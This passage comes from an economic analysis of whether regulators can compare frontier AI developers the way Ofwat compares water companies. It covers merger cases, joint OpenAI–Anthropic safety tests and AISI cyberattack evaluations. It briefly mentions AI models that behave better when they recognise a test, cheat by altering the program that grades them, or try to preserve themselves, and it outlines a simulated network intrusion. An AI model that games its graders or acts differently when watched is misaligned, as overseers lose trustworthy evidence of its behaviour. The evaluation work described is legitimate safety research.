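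Losing a top performer was a more direct cost, which the CMA put at about £9 million over 25 years and Ofwat at £43 million by 2025. They disagreed mainly about whether Bournemouth would have stayed near the top. Ofwat relied on how companies' rankings had moved in the past, while the CMA gave more weight to business plans, which suggested that Bournemouth would drop out of the best quarter. The CMA estimated that weaker service targets would add £15 million to £23 million over five years, and Ofwat £8 million to £66 million. The CMA concluded that the harm was not significant enough to count as prejudice, so it had no power to impose a remedy, although Ofwat had asked for one.

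Pennon bought Bristol Water, which served 1.2 million people, in June 2021. The estimates in pounds are blacked out in the published documents, but the documents show that Pennon and Ofwat disagreed even about whether the merger would do harm. Oxera, now advising Pennon, argued that the merger would probably improve the comparison, because when a company below the benchmark disappears, the cutoff for the best quarter of companies moves slightly up the ranking and the standard becomes tougher. Ofwat replied that most companies are below the benchmark, so this reasoning would make most mergers look beneficial. It attributed nearly all of the difference between its estimate and one of Oxera's to whether one small company was counted as a separate comparator.

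Ofwat's main concern was that merging the figures for South West Water and Bristol Water would make the formulas less precise. The two companies differ in how densely their customers live, and merged figures would hide some of that difference. The formulas would then be worse at estimating how density affects costs, so some companies would receive too much money and others too little.

In its December 2021 decision, *Completed acquisition by Pennon Group plc of Bristol Water Holdings UK Limited*, the CMA found that the merger would hardly change the formulas' results in standard statistical tests. But the merger would materially change some companies' allowances, and the CMA saw a realistic prospect of prejudice. The CMA reports that Pennon agreed to keep supplying separate information for South West Water and Bristol Water to avoid an in-depth inquiry. Pennon also kept separate price controls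 for the Bristol region, according to Pennon Group's *CMA clears Bristol Water merger with South West Water* (2022). The CMA accepted this arrangement in March 2022. Pennon made a similar promise when it bought Sutton and East Surrey Water, according to Water Magazine's *Competition and Markets Authority clears Sutton and East Surrey Water merger* (2024).

Separate reporting lets the companies save money by merging while Ofwat keeps much of its data. But one owner then produces both sets of figures, and under Shleifer's rule that owner could raise the price at one company by letting costs rise at the other. In the Bournemouth case, the CMA thought separate service figures would still be useful because service depends partly on local pipes and managers. Two AI laboratories with one owner could also report their costs separately, but the same people would decide when either laboratory's models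 were safe to release.

### Two developers test each other's models

The closest thing AI developers have to Ofwat's rankings is a set of safety test results that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 27 August 2025. Early that summer, each company had run its own tests on the other's publicly released models.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), attempts by a model to preserve itself, whistleblowing and willingness to help people do harm. It also tested whether models were able to undermine safety tests and human oversight. The exercise covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI &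 Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards normally placed on their models, so the results are better evidence about the models themselves than about the products customers use.

VentureBeat reports that both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, resisted prompts meant to bypass their restrictions, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3, so a difference in care between the two companies cannot fully explain the results.

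OpenAI could have reported this about its own models, but a regulator would then have had only OpenAI's word. Praise for o3 is more convincing from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers. A regulator can also see that the pattern appeared in two sets of tests that different companies designed. Still, two companies that test each other may both prefer to test leniently, much as two firms may both prefer to report high costs.

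Asianet Newsable notes that the exercise was not meant to rank the companies. Each company chose its own tests, so a regulator could not directly compare OpenAI's findings about Claude with Anthropic's findings about o3.

### One test for both developers

The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, comes closer to a common exam. In the spring of 2026, it gave models from both companies the same tests of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. One set contained 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the scores at expert level:

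| Model | Developer | Expert-level tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

Another test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. The model starts without a password and has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. This takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two.

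The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted the most useful finding for a regulator, which was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos but, unlike Mythos, was generally available. A report from either company alone would have shown a dangerous ability and one decision about release, without the other company's decision to compare it with. With both results, the regulator can ask OpenAI what safeguards justify the wider release, or ask Anthropic whether its restrictions are still worthwhile when a similar model is on sale.

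The scores measure what a model can do, so she cannot tell from them which company was right. A high score is not a sign of carelessness, since a company with strong safeguards may be able to release a capable model safely. The simulated networks were also small and undefended, so the results may overstate what a model could do to a well-protected company.

The ranking at the top is uncertain too. If a quarter of the 95 tasks were at expert level, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would be less than one task. On The Last Ones, the two models differ by one success in ten attempts, which could easily be luck. The gap of about 20 percentage points between each company's stronger and weaker model is a firmer result.

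AISI reports that in later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Even this difference is weak evidence. If two equally good models make ten attempts each and succeed nine times in total, their scores will differ by at least three about 37 percent of the time. The newer Mythos also became the first model to complete a harder simulation, Cooling Tower, which suggests that it had really improved, so a regulator relying on the earlier results would already have had outdated information.

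### Why scores may not be comparable

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds in 20 percent of single attempts has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. One developer could publish the lower figure and another the higher one for equally capable models. Scores also depend on the computing budget. On The Last Ones, AISI gave some models an average of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It gave others 15 attempts with 10 million tokens but only five with 100 million, so their scores at the larger budget are less certain. The software tools a tester provides, such as a way to run code or keep notes, can also change the result.

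Comparison can also mislead when some models recognise tests more often than others. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10 percent of the situations they do not recognise as tests, and never in tests they recognise. One recognises 80 percent of the tests, so it misbehaves in 2 percent of them. The other recognises 20 percent and misbehaves in 8 percent. The first would look four times as safe, although both behave equally badly in real use. Ofwat does not have this problem, because a water main leaks at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it.

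Testers also have to decide what to do when a model cheats, for example by changing the program that marks its work. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheated on 15 of those 60. It scores 60 percent if the tester counts the 15 as passes, 45 percent if the tester counts them as failures, and about 53 percent if the tester leaves them out. A rival that passed 50 tasks without cheating is ahead only if the 15 count as failures. In a test of ability, any of these rules may be defensible, as long as the tester applies the same one to every model. In a safety test, the cheating may be the most important result, and a single score can hide it.

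Developers publish much of their information in *system cards*, documents that describe a new model and how the company tested it. Companies largely choose the measures themselves. If two companies each ran the same ten tests and published five at random, they would have an average of only 2.5 published tests in common. If each published its five best results instead, both companies' models would look safer than they were.

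A single outside tester with fixed rules can remove most of these differences, though models may still vary in how often they recognise a test. But the tester's mistakes would affect every developer at once, as Irregular's did.

### Too few developers

Even with perfect tests, a regulator could not copy Ofwat's method, because there are too few frontier developers. A formula with four cost drivers and a constant has five unknown numbers, and one observation from each of three developers is not enough to determine them. Ofwat found it harder to build reliable formulas for wastewater, with 10 companies, than for water, with 18.

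The typical error in a simple average of independent figures is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of companies. Going from 18 companies to 17 raises the error by 2.9 percent, not far from the CMA's estimate of about 4 percent in the Bournemouth case. Going from three to two raises it by 22 percent. The small sums in the water cases are therefore a poor guide to the value of one frontier developer as a comparator.

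Ofwat can draw on several years of figures to compare water companies, which report on the same networks every year and use common definitions for many of the results. An AI developer replaces its models within months, and its spending rises so fast that last year's costs are a poor guide to this year's. When a developer's score changes, the regulator has to work out whether the model, the test or the computing budget caused the change. It could keep part of the test the same each year, but the easier tasks soon stop distinguishing between models. By early 2026, according to The Decoder, every current frontier model had solved all of AISI's basic tasks.

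Comparing a few companies is sometimes enough. She can see without a formula that two companies treated similar cyber abilities differently, and two or three careful descriptions of how companies test a model may be more useful to her than a ranking.

### Whether comparison changes what developers do

There is no clear public case of a frontier developer changing its conduct because a published comparison showed it behind a rival. When OpenAI (2025) published its half of the joint exercise, it said that GPT-5, released after the tests, was substantially better in areas such as sycophancy. But GPT-5 came out that same summer, so most of the work on it had probably been done before the results were known. Developers may also fix faults that outside testers find, but this is a benefit of testing, which would be possible with only one developer.

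Published safety rankings work by embarrassing developers that score badly. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risks, gives leading developers letter grades for safety in its AI Safety Index. A bad grade may put off customers or recruits, but it carries no penalty. Because outsiders depend heavily on what companies disclose, a developer may be able to improve its grade by publishing more about its tests without making them more thorough.

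Ofwat publishes rankings as well, but a water company that spends more than the benchmark allows must also pay part of the excess itself, whether or not its managers care where it ranks.

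## Weighing duplicated cost against better information

Ofwat can compare water companies at almost no extra cost, because every region needs one anyway. A regulator who wants a second frontier developer to compare with the first must accept a second set of training costs. Auriol and Laffont (1992), in *Regulation by Duopoly*, studied when a second firm is worth the duplicated cost.

*Regulated Competition under Increasing Returns to Scale* (Greve and Keiding, 2010) describes Auriol and Laffont's model, in which everyone knows the firms' fixed costs but only the firm knows its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The regulator chooses between one firm and two. Auriol and Laffont identify three effects that can justify paying the fixed cost twice: sampling, yardstick comparison and rising marginal cost.

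### Three reasons to pay a fixed cost twice

The sampling effect makes production cheaper. Suppose the public needs 10 units, and a firm's unit cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4. A single firm's expected unit cost is 3. If there are two firms and their costs are independent, at least one has the low cost three-quarters of the time, so the cheaper firm's expected unit cost is 2.5. This saves an average of 5 on 10 units.

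Yardstick comparison removes information rent, the extra profit a firm can make because the regulator doesn't know its costs. A lone firm with a unit cost of 2 could claim a cost of 4 and keep an extra 20 on 10 units. The firm has the low cost half the time, so comparing its report with that of a firm with related costs saves the regulator 10 on average, provided that the firms do not collude and can bear the penalties.

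Marginal cost may also rise as a firm produces more. Suppose it costs *q*²/5 to make *q* units. One firm making 10 units spends 20, while two firms making 5 each spend 10 in total. The regulator would gain from splitting production this way even if she knew every cost. The effect is probably small for serving AI models, which are easy to copy. It may be larger in research, if one huge laboratory is harder to manage than two smaller ones.

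*Monopole ou duopole* (Auriol, 1993) assumes that each firm's cost per unit stays the same however much it produces. Splitting production between two firms would therefore save nothing, so only one of them produces. The public pays the other firm's fixed cost only for information and a better choice of producer. In AI, this would mean training two frontier models and putting only one on sale.

### What one firm's secret costs the public

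To work out how much a second firm is worth, the regulator first needs to know how well she can do with one. Armstrong and Sappington give general formulas, which a small example can illustrate. At a price of *p*, buyers want 10 − *p* units and gain (10 − *p*)²/2 beyond what they pay, which is 32 at a price of 2, 18 at 4 and 8 at 6. The firm's unit cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4, and the public pays its fixed cost separately.

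If the regulator could see the unit cost, she would set the price equal to it, and the public would gain 25 on average. If she can't see it, a low-cost firm can claim a cost of 4, sell 6 units and make 2 on each, so she would have to pay it 12 to report its true cost. The public would then gain 32 − 12 = 20 from a low-cost firm and 18 from a high-cost one, or 19 on average.

She can do slightly better by making high-cost reports less attractive. A firm that reports a cost of 4 must charge 6, at which it sells only 4 units, and hand over the 8 it appears to earn. A low-cost firm would now gain only 8 by lying, so she has to give it only 8 to tell the truth. The public gains 24 from a low-cost firm and 8 + 8 = 16 from a high-cost one, an average of 20. Even the best rule therefore leaves the public 5 worse off than if she could see the firm's cost, and some buyers go without because the price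 is too high.

This calculation gives no weight to the firm's profit. If the regulator values a dollar of profit as much as a dollar kept by buyers, the 12 she pays is not a loss, and the total gain is 25 again. Armstrong and Sappington mention one reason to give profit less weight: many of the shareholders may live elsewhere. A European regulator might take this view of American AI developers.

### Before or after the firms know their costs

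Auriol and Laffont found that hidden information generally favours two firms if the regulator fixes the number of firms before they learn their costs, and one firm if she does so afterwards.

Suppose she must decide before the firms learn their costs, and the probability *s* that their costs are the same is 0.8. With two firms, at least one has the low cost 60 percent of the time. If the cheaper firm serves everyone at cost, the public gains 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 18 = 26.4 on average. If she could see costs, one firm would give the public 25, so the second would be worth 1.4. If she can't see costs, one firm gives only 20, but two firms still give 26.4 because she can compare their reports, so the second is worth 6.4.

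Hidden costs raise the value of the second firm even if the two firms' costs are independent, so that one firm's report can't be used to check the other's. The second firm is then worth 3.5 if she can see costs and 6 if she can't, because a firm that exaggerates its cost may lose all its business to its rival.

Now suppose both firms already exist and know their costs, which are independent. A government wants two lots of a product and can buy both from one firm or one from each. Each lot costs a low-cost firm 10 and a high-cost firm 14. A firm that makes both lots pays 8 for overtime, while using a second factory costs an extra 3. If one firm has a low cost and the other a high one, splitting the order costs 10 + 14 + 3 = 27 and giving it all to the low-cost firm costs 20 + 8 = 28, so a government that could see the costs would split the order.

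If the government can't see the firms' costs, a low-cost firm that claims a high cost gains 4 on every lot it receives. Under a rule that always splits the order, a firm that lies always gets one lot, so the government has to pay each low-cost firm a rent of 4. If the government instead gives the whole order to the cheaper firm whenever the reports differ, a firm that lies gets a lot only half the time, and the rent falls to 2. On average, splitting the order when the reports differ saves 0.5 in production costs but adds 2 in rent, so the government should use one supplier in these cases.

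A second firm is useful in both examples because the first firm fears losing business to it. In the first example, the regulator has to pay a fixed cost to create that threat. In the second, the threat already exists, and promising each firm a share of the order weakens it.

The argument for two firms is weaker if the regulator can charge a firm before it learns its cost. *Franchise Bidding, Regulation and Investment Costs*, a theoretical study of monopoly franchises, finds that auctioning the right to serve the market removes the need for incentive regulation when firms make an investment they cannot recover before they know their marginal cost. In the example, a single firm that may keep 12 if its cost is low expects 6 on average, so it would pay up to 6 in advance. The public would then gain 19 + 6 = 25, the same as if the regulator could see the firm's cost, and with *s* at 0.8 the second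 firm would again be worth only 1.4. But a firm whose cost turned out to be high would have paid 6 and received nothing in return, and it might demand a better deal or withdraw.

### Which case fits AI training

Training looks more like the first case. A developer must spend most of the money before it knows how capable the model will be, what it will cost to serve or how it will behave. A government that funds a new laboratory or fixes the number of licences for the next generation of models would be choosing before anyone has this information. Auriol and Laffont's result then favours a second developer.

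A health ministry choosing between two finished models is in the second case. The developers have already paid for training and know their serving costs, so their private knowledge of those costs is a reason to give the whole contract to one of them, at least if one developer's costs are unrelated to the other's.

Mergers fall between these two cases. Two established developers know their current costs, and some of their advantages, such as skilled staff or cheap long-term chip contracts, will last for years. But developers replace their models within months, and a merger determines who will train the next ones, whose costs nobody knows yet. The more the next model differs from the current one, the closer a merger decision is to the first case.

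Auriol and Laffont's model assumes that the regulator knows the fixed cost, so she can weigh it against what she will learn. This assumption fits the industry badly, because a frontier developer's fixed cost is mostly research and training, which is one of the things she knows least about. A developer that wants permission to merge, or wants her to keep a rival out, also has a reason to exaggerate how much a second research programme would waste.

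### One regulated firm against two competitors

The regulator may not need to regulate the two firms' prices, because competition can help hold them down. Armstrong and Sappington compare one regulated firm with two unregulated ones that sell identical products, know each other's costs and compete on price.

In the example, if both firms have a unit cost of 2, competition drives the price down to 2. If both have a cost of 4, the price is 4. If their costs differ, the low-cost firm charges just under 4, takes the whole market and makes a profit of 2 × 6 = 12. The price is therefore 2 with probability *s*/2 and about 4 otherwise.

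| | Profit has no weight | Profit has full weight |
|---|---|---|
| One regulated firm | 20 | 25 |
| Two competitors, *s* = 0.5 | 21.5 | 27.5 |
| Two competitors, *s* = 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Gain from two competitors, *s* = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gain from two competitors, *s* = 1 | 5 | 0 |

Since the public pays the fixed costs, the last two rows also show the most that a second fixed cost may be. For any *s* from 0.5, where the costs are independent, to 1, where they are always the same, the limits are

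*7s − 2 if profit has no weight*

*5(1 − s) if profit has full weight*

The effect of similarity between the firms on the case for having two therefore depends on how much the regulator values their profit. If she worries about rents, she wants firms with similar costs, because they compete away each other's profit. If she doesn't mind who gets the money, she mainly wants a better chance of finding a low-cost producer. That chance is 75 percent when the firms' costs are independent and only 50 percent, the same as with one firm, when they are identical. In this example, similarity strengthens the case for two firms if she values a dollar of profit at less than about 58 cents, and weakens it if she values profit more highly.

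Anthropic's accounts give a rough sense of scale. The regulated firm in the example has average sales of 20, so if profit has no weight, a second fixed cost is justified up to a limit of between 7.5 and 25 percent of sales, depending on *s*. Anthropic spent about 36 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on computing for training, research and internal use. For two companies of equal size, one such bill is 18 percent of their joint revenue, which the example would justify only if *s* were above 0.8. If a second developer duplicated only the final training runs, and these took a tenth of the bill, the share would be about 2 percent, and two developers would be better for any *s*. The unit costs of 2 and 4 are invented, so these results are not estimates for the industry, but they show how much the answer depends on the overlap between research programmes.

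The result also depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose demand is 3(6 − *p*), so that buyers still want 6 units at a price of 4 but 12 at a price of 2. If profit has no weight and the firms' costs are independent, the single regulated firm now does better by 1.5, because two competitors leave the price at 4 three-quarters of the time and high prices do more harm when buyers are sensitive to them. Demand for AI may well be like this, since a business that uses a model to check a sample of its documents might check all of them if the price halved.

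Two similar firms may also need a subsidy to enter. When *s* is 1 they never make a profit, so neither could recover a fixed cost of even 1. Armstrong and Sappington consider this a coherent argument for helping a second firm enter the market. The firms need less help if their products differ, because price competition is then weaker.

### A rival that is never the cheapest

A second supplier can be useful even if it always costs more than the first. Suppose the regulator can turn to outside suppliers with a known unit cost of 5 and no fixed cost, while the main firm's cost is still 2 or 4. She tells the main firm to charge 2 or leave. A low-cost firm stays and earns no rent, while a high-cost firm leaves and buyers pay the outside suppliers 5. If the regulator gives no weight to profit, the public gains (32 + 12.5)/2 = 22.25 on average, compared with 20 from the regulated firm alone.

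The more expensive supplier does the work half the time. This wastes money, but less than the buyer would otherwise pay in rent to keep the main firm honest. Auriol similarly found that a regulator with two firms should not always choose the one with the lower production cost.

A frontier developer that trails the leader could play this part, or an open model that anyone can run. But the regulator would have to be willing to drop the leader, and the substitute would have to be good enough for hospitals and banks to use. If the substitute's unit cost were above 6 in the example, the threat would have no effect. A regulator who gives profit full weight would also gain nothing from the threat, since she doesn't mind paying the rent.

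### When the regulator cannot pay the firm

A regulator can reward honest reports only if she can pay a firm or take money from it, but many regulators can only set prices. Suppose the public still covers the fixed costs, but the regulator can make no other payments. If she wants a single firm to keep operating whatever its cost, her best option is to cap the price at 4. A low-cost firm then sells 6 units at 4 and keeps a profit of 12.

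This gives 18 if profit has no weight and 24 if it has full weight. Two competitors with independent costs do better by 3.5 in either case. The gain doesn't depend on the weight because the capped firm and the two competitors make the same average profit, 6. When the competitors' costs are always equal, the gain from having two is 7 if profit has no weight and 1 if it has full weight. Armstrong and Sappington prove that two competitors always beat one firm restricted in this way if the second fixed cost is small.

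Frontier AI has no price cap today, and without one the monopolist in the example would charge 6 or 7, depending on its cost. On the same accounting, two competitors with independent costs would be better than the monopolist by 15.25 if profit has no weight and by 8.75 if it has full weight. A regulator with weaker powers over a single developer should therefore accept more duplicated cost to have two.

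Paying the fixed costs separately may also be impossible. The sales price then has to cover them, and two firms need a higher price than one to break even at the same total output. *Regulated competition under increasing returns to scale* (Greve and Keiding, 2015), a later version of the same paper, studies this case. A regulator with one firm has to let it earn enough to make reporting its cost honestly worthwhile, and she may have to forbid production if the reported cost is too high. In a numerical example, the best rule produces an average gain of 8.51, compared with about 7.65 from an unregulated monopoly, but it shuts the firm down when its cost is in the top tenth of the possible range.

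In Greve and Keiding's alternative, two firms produce and the regulator treats both as if they had the higher of the two reported costs, while favouring the firm that reported the lower one. Each firm then does best by reporting its true cost, although the lower-cost firm keeps some rent. Two firms waste money by producing separately, but they produce more in total than a single firm would, and in some cases the extra output makes up for the waste.

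### Beyond two developers

If the regulator sells licences, she can raise more money by offering fewer of them. Suppose three developers would pay at most 10, 8 and 3 for a licence, and each winner pays the highest losing bid. One licence brings in 8, while two bring in 3 each, or 6 in total. With more licences on sale, a developer can win with a lower bid. A licence is also worth less to its owner if more rivals have one.

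This can change the best number of firms. In the earlier example of Mankiw and Whinston's entry model, with a fixed cost of 1, three firms gave the public the largest total gain, 27, while two gave 26.4. If identical firms bid all their expected profit for a licence, three licences raise 9 in total and two raise 12.2. Armstrong and Sappington cite an estimate that raising a dollar in taxes costs a developed economy about 30 cents beyond the dollar itself. If licence revenue replaces taxes, each dollar of it brings an extra 30 cents. The total gain becomes 29.7 with three firms and 30.1 with two, so two firms are now better than three.

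In *Designing a Private Industry*, Dana and Spier (1994) let the bids determine whether one firm produces, two firms produce, or the government produces for itself. They found that when the government does not know the firms' costs, it should choose two firms less often, and produce for itself more often, than it would with full information. The bidders already know their own costs, so their result agrees with Auriol and Laffont's for late decisions.

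McGuire and Riordan (1995), in *Incomplete Information and Optimal Market Structure*, found a similar bias towards one supplier in a model of publicly funded drug abuse treatment, where patients benefit from a choice of provider. The bias holds when the firms' profit is a moderate burden on the public, but hidden information may favour two suppliers when the burden is large.

A regulator whose main concern is AI safety should not let licence revenue decide how many developers there are. Selling a limited number of licences can still be useful for other reasons. *Designing a market structure when firms compete for the right to serve the market* considers a government that cannot regulate firms after they enter. If only the firms know their entry costs, too many enter when entry is unrestricted, and auctioning the right number of licences corrects this. But the government has to know the right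 number, which is what the regulator is trying to work out.

Political considerations can favour admitting more firms. Armstrong and Sappington describe a model by Laffont and Tirole in which politicians rely on a better-informed regulator to advise them on whether to admit a competitor. The existing firm has a reason to influence the regulator's advice, since a competitor would reduce its profit. Politicians who suspect such influence may do best to admit another firm even when the regulator recommends against it.

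### Research contests

Frontier developers compete to discover things as well as to sell them. In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1999) studied contests in which a sponsor offers a prize for the best innovation and charges firms to enter. According to Armstrong and Sappington, they found that admitting two firms is often best.

In the model, the likely quality of the best innovation depends only on the contestants' total research effort. A lone contestant would win the prize without any effort, so the sponsor needs at least two. Suppose she wants 100 units of effort, each unit costs a contestant 1, and each contestant also has a fixed cost of 5. She sets the prize just high enough to produce this effort and sets the entry fee so that contestants break even.

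| Contestants | Prize | Entry fee | Cost to sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 45 | 110 |
| 3 | 150 | 11.7 | 115 |
| 4 | 133.3 | 3.3 | 120 |

The sponsor ends up paying for the effort, which is always 100, and for every contestant's fixed costs. Each contestant after the second therefore costs the sponsor another 5 without adding to the research.

This can change if the contestants are unequal. Fullerton and McAfee's technical appendix (1996) compares the cost of the weakest contestant with the average cost of everyone admitted. Two contestants are best if this ratio never falls as the sponsor admits more firms in order of cost, lowest first. Suppose instead that one firm pays 1 for each unit of effort and two others pay 1.8. With the leader and one rival, the sponsor needs a prize of 280 and spends about 219 after entry fees. With both rivals, the sponsor needs a prize of 230 and spends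 about 212. The research costs more, but the leader's profit after the entry fee falls from about 80 to about 63. If one developer is clearly the most efficient, a third may therefore be worth its fixed cost.

Another problem is that if one contestant has a large enough head start, none of them will do any further research, as the appendix shows. With a prize of 200 and effort costing 1 per unit, this happens if one unit of effort has less than a 0.5 percent chance of beating the leader's existing result. Paying a weak developer to compete with a strong one might therefore produce no new research.

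In the model, the sponsor has no reason to want variety, because 100 units of effort in one laboratory count the same as 50 in each of two. If separate developers would try different methods, adding a third developer could be worth more than the model implies. AI developers also earn money from many products, so a company that comes second can still do well, whereas the runner-up in the contest gets nothing.

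### From production costs to safety

None of these models includes accidents. They apply to AI safety only by analogy, with a safe system in the role of a firm with a low unit cost.

The sampling effect works for costs because customers leave the more expensive firm on their own. They may not leave a less safe developer, whose model could be cheaper and just as useful. The analogy therefore holds only if a regulator has tests good enough to tell safe systems from unsafe ones and the power to block a release. If each of two developers independently has a 30 percent chance of producing an unsafe system, the relevant figure with such a regulator is the 9 percent chance that both do. If both systems go on sale, the chance that at least one unsafe system is in use is 51 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single developer.

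In yardstick comparison, the money a developer saves by doing less safety work than it claims is the equivalent of an information rent. An ordinary rent moves money from the public to shareholders, so a regulator who gives profit full weight can ignore it. But if a developer saves 5 by skipping a test and adds 50 to the expected harm from accidents, society as a whole loses 45, whatever weight the regulator gives profit. A safety regulator should therefore care about such savings as much as a price regulator who gives profit no weight cares about rents.

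In Auriol and Laffont's model, firms hide a cost they cannot change, whereas an AI developer chooses how carefully to test. To encourage careful testing by comparing developers, a regulator needs some measure that improves when a developer takes more care. Paying developers for honest reports also can't reveal a flaw that neither of them has noticed.

Developers with similar testing costs are easier to compare, so the regulator can more easily tell when one is cutting corners, but developers with similar methods are more likely to have the same flaw. Ideally, she would want two developers with similar costs but different methods, so that *s* is high and ρ is low. This combination may be hard to find, because the shared suppliers and staff that make developers' costs alike also tend to make their methods alike.

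## How another competitor changes speed and shared risk

A second developer makes it more likely that the public gets a working system, but also more likely that it suffers a disaster, because one developer is enough to cause either outcome. The second developer may also change how fast the first developer works and how carefully it tests.

### One success is enough, and so is one disaster

In the earlier example, a working system is worth 100 and a second developer is worth 11 after its cost. Suppose each developer also has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs the public 1,000. With one developer, the expected loss is 10. If disasters are independent, two developers have a 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent chance of causing at least one, so the expected loss is 19.9. The second developer therefore adds 9.9 to the expected loss, which cuts its net value from 11 to 1.1.

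A third developer would add 6.3 in redundancy but 9.8 in expected loss, so the public would be better off without it even if it cost nothing. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is already 91 percent with two, so it can't rise much, but the chance of a disaster grows almost in proportion to the number of developers and reaches 9.6 percent with ten.

Correlation makes redundancy less valuable, but it also reduces the added hazard. If the second developer would cause a disaster only when the first causes one anyway, it adds no expected loss. Let ρ be the correlation between ordinary failures, as before, and *d* the correlation between disasters. The second developer's net value is

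*21(1 − ρ) − 9.9(1 − d) − 10*

| | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 1.1 | 6.05 | 11 |
| ρ = 0.25 | −4.15 | 0.8 | 5.75 |
| ρ = 0.5 | −9.4 | −4.45 | 0.5 |

The second developer is most valuable when ordinary failures are unrelated and disasters have a common cause. If ordinary failures and disasters have the same correlation, ρ, the second developer's net value is 11.1(1 − ρ) − 10, which is positive only when ρ is below about 0.1. Even if disasters are perfectly correlated, the public faces the same 1 percent risk of disaster as with a single developer.

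The calculation assumes that a second disaster does no further harm once the first has happened. That is true of human extinction, but two ordinary accidents do twice the damage of one. If the harms add up, the second developer adds an expected loss of 10 regardless of how correlated the developers' failures are.

It also assumes that every developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it is the most successful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) compares this assumption with one in which only the winner of a race can cause a disaster. With three developers that each have a 1 percent chance of causing one, the total risk is 3 percent under the first assumption and 1 percent under the second. Under the second, extra developers raise the risk only by making the winner less careful. The break-ins during security tests in 2026 fit the first assumption better,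 because none of the four developers involved had to win a race first.

In this example, the second developer's remaining value of 1.1 disappears if having a rival changes each developer's behaviour enough to raise its chance of disaster from 1 percent to just 1.06 percent.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the first formal model of how another competitor changes speed and shared risk in an AI race. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

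A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But each of the *n* teams would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases the lower safety level costs *ε/n*. The gain and the cost balance when

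*s = μ/(en)*

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams mean less safety, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose from a dangerous system.

The formulas for teams that know more are longer. For *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
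| Everyone's ability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' abilities makes the race more dangerous here because a team takes more risks to stay ahead when it knows a rival is close behind. When abilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 has a safety level of 0.2, and a leader ahead by 1 has full safety.

Adding teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own ability, because only weak teams then take large risks and the winner of a large race is rarely weak. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. But if ability matters less, with *μ* at 1, the chance rises from 56 to 72 percent.

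The size of the leader's advantage also matters in the model Jensen and colleagues use, where developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a subsidy that helps a weak developer catch up leads both developers to cut corners on safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful, but a small subsidy may make one more likely. A regulator who pays for a strong second developer to improve redundancy may therefore make the race more dangerous.

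### What makes developers hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November, separates the reasons developers go too fast. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A slower developer has more time for safety research before it reaches each new level of capability, but is exposed for longer to the dangers of its existing models. A catastrophe at one developer destroys the value of all developers.

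Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer accepts it. The answer is the *hurdle*:

*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

*N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a developer values income that comes a month later. *κ* measures how much arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half. With that *κ*, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

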